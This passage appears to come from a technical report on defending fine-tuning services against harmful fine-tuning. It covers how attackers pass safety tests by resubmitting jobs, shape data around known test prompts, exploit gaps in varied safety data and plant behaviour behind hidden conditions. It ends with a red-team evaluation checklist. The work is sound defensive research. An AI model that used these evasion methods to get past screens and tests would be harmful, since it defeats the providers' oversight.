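Keeping the safety data secret makes it harder for an attacker to see which requests the data leaves out. The benefit is limited because providers publish the categories they prohibit, and an attacker can learn a lot by sending requests to the finished model. Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure when everyone knows the method and only a key is secret. BackdoorAlign's secret prefix resembles such a key, but an ordinary collection of refusals doesn't, because an attacker can guess much of its contents.

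Keeping the final tests secret is more valuable than keeping the safety data secret. An attacker who knows the test prompts can choose training data that leaves the model's answers to them unchanged, so the provider has no independent check. Detailed feedback on failures also reveals something about the tests. OpenAI tells customers which test categories a model failed, which helps honest customers fix their data but also helps attackers adjust theirs. A provider could give details after a first failure and have a person review the account after several failures.

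Varying the safety data between jobs prevents an attacker from relying on one fixed set. The provider should draw new wordings and formats from a large private pool for each job, but still include every kind of harmful request it wants to cover. If each job included only a random half of those kinds, a particular kind would be missing from at least one of five jobs about 97 percent of the time, so an attacker who can submit five jobs would probably get the gap they need.

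An attacker can also weaken the final test by submitting the same job repeatedly. If a harmful model has a one-in-four chance of passing, and the provider draws new test prompts each time, five submissions give the attacker about a 76 percent chance of getting at least one model through. The provider can counter this by combining results from similar jobs, so earlier failures count against later attempts.

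### Combining mixing with screening and tests

Screening can reduce the harmful fraction to a level where mixing works. Suppose a customer uploads 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful, and the provider detects and removes 90 percent of the harmful ones. The 20 harmful examples left are 2.4 percent of the remaining 820. In the SafeGrad experiments, simple mixing did about as well as gradient projection when 5 percent of the data was harmful, but much worse at 20 percent.

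The same attack can defeat several defenses for the same reason, so multiplying their failure rates would be a mistake. Three checks that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss only 0.1 percent if their failures were independent, but subtly harmful data can pass the screen, keep its full weight during training and affect only behavior that the final test doesn't cover. Li and colleagues found that defenses from one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another. That is a good reason to use several defenses, but the combination needs its own tests.

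The provider of a closed service has another chance to catch what these checks miss. To use a behavior tied to a hidden condition, the attacker has to send the provider's servers a request that meets the condition. Filtering and monitoring there can catch harmful answers even if the provider never finds the condition in the training data.

### Tests before a claim of resistance

Before claiming that a service resists deliberate attack, a provider should require at least the following:

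1. State what the attacker knows and may do, including the largest upload, the number of jobs and the training settings that customers control.
2. Show that each attack works without the defense. A low harmful compliance rate means nothing if the attack would have failed anyway.
3. Test harmful fractions from 0 to 100 percent, including intermediate ones, at the largest job size, the most epochs and the highest learning rate the service allows. Antibody's protection weakened noticeably once the learning rate reached 0.0001.
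4. Give a separate team a full description of the defense and let it revise its data after seeing the results. Repeat the exercise with and without access to the safety examples to measure how much secrecy contributes.
5. Report the most harmful model from a stated number of attempts, since an attacker will use the best result and not the average.
6. Test the tuned models on categories, formats, languages and subjects that the safety data leaves out, and under conditions taken from the uploaded file. Report the worst group as well as the average.
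7. Measure harmful content and refusals separately. In Akram and colleagues' comparison, the model with the least harmful content was not the one that refused most often, although they used only ten prompts and one run per method.
8. Run the complete service, then repeat the tests with the screen or the safety data switched off, to find out which part provides the protection.
9. Run clean customer jobs with the same settings and report task scores and over-refusal.

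A provider that has completed only the third test can reasonably claim resistance to the particular harmful datasets it used, up to the fractions and job sizes it tried. To claim resistance to attackers who know about the safety data, it needs the fourth and fifth tests, and it should report the number of attempts and how much time the team had.
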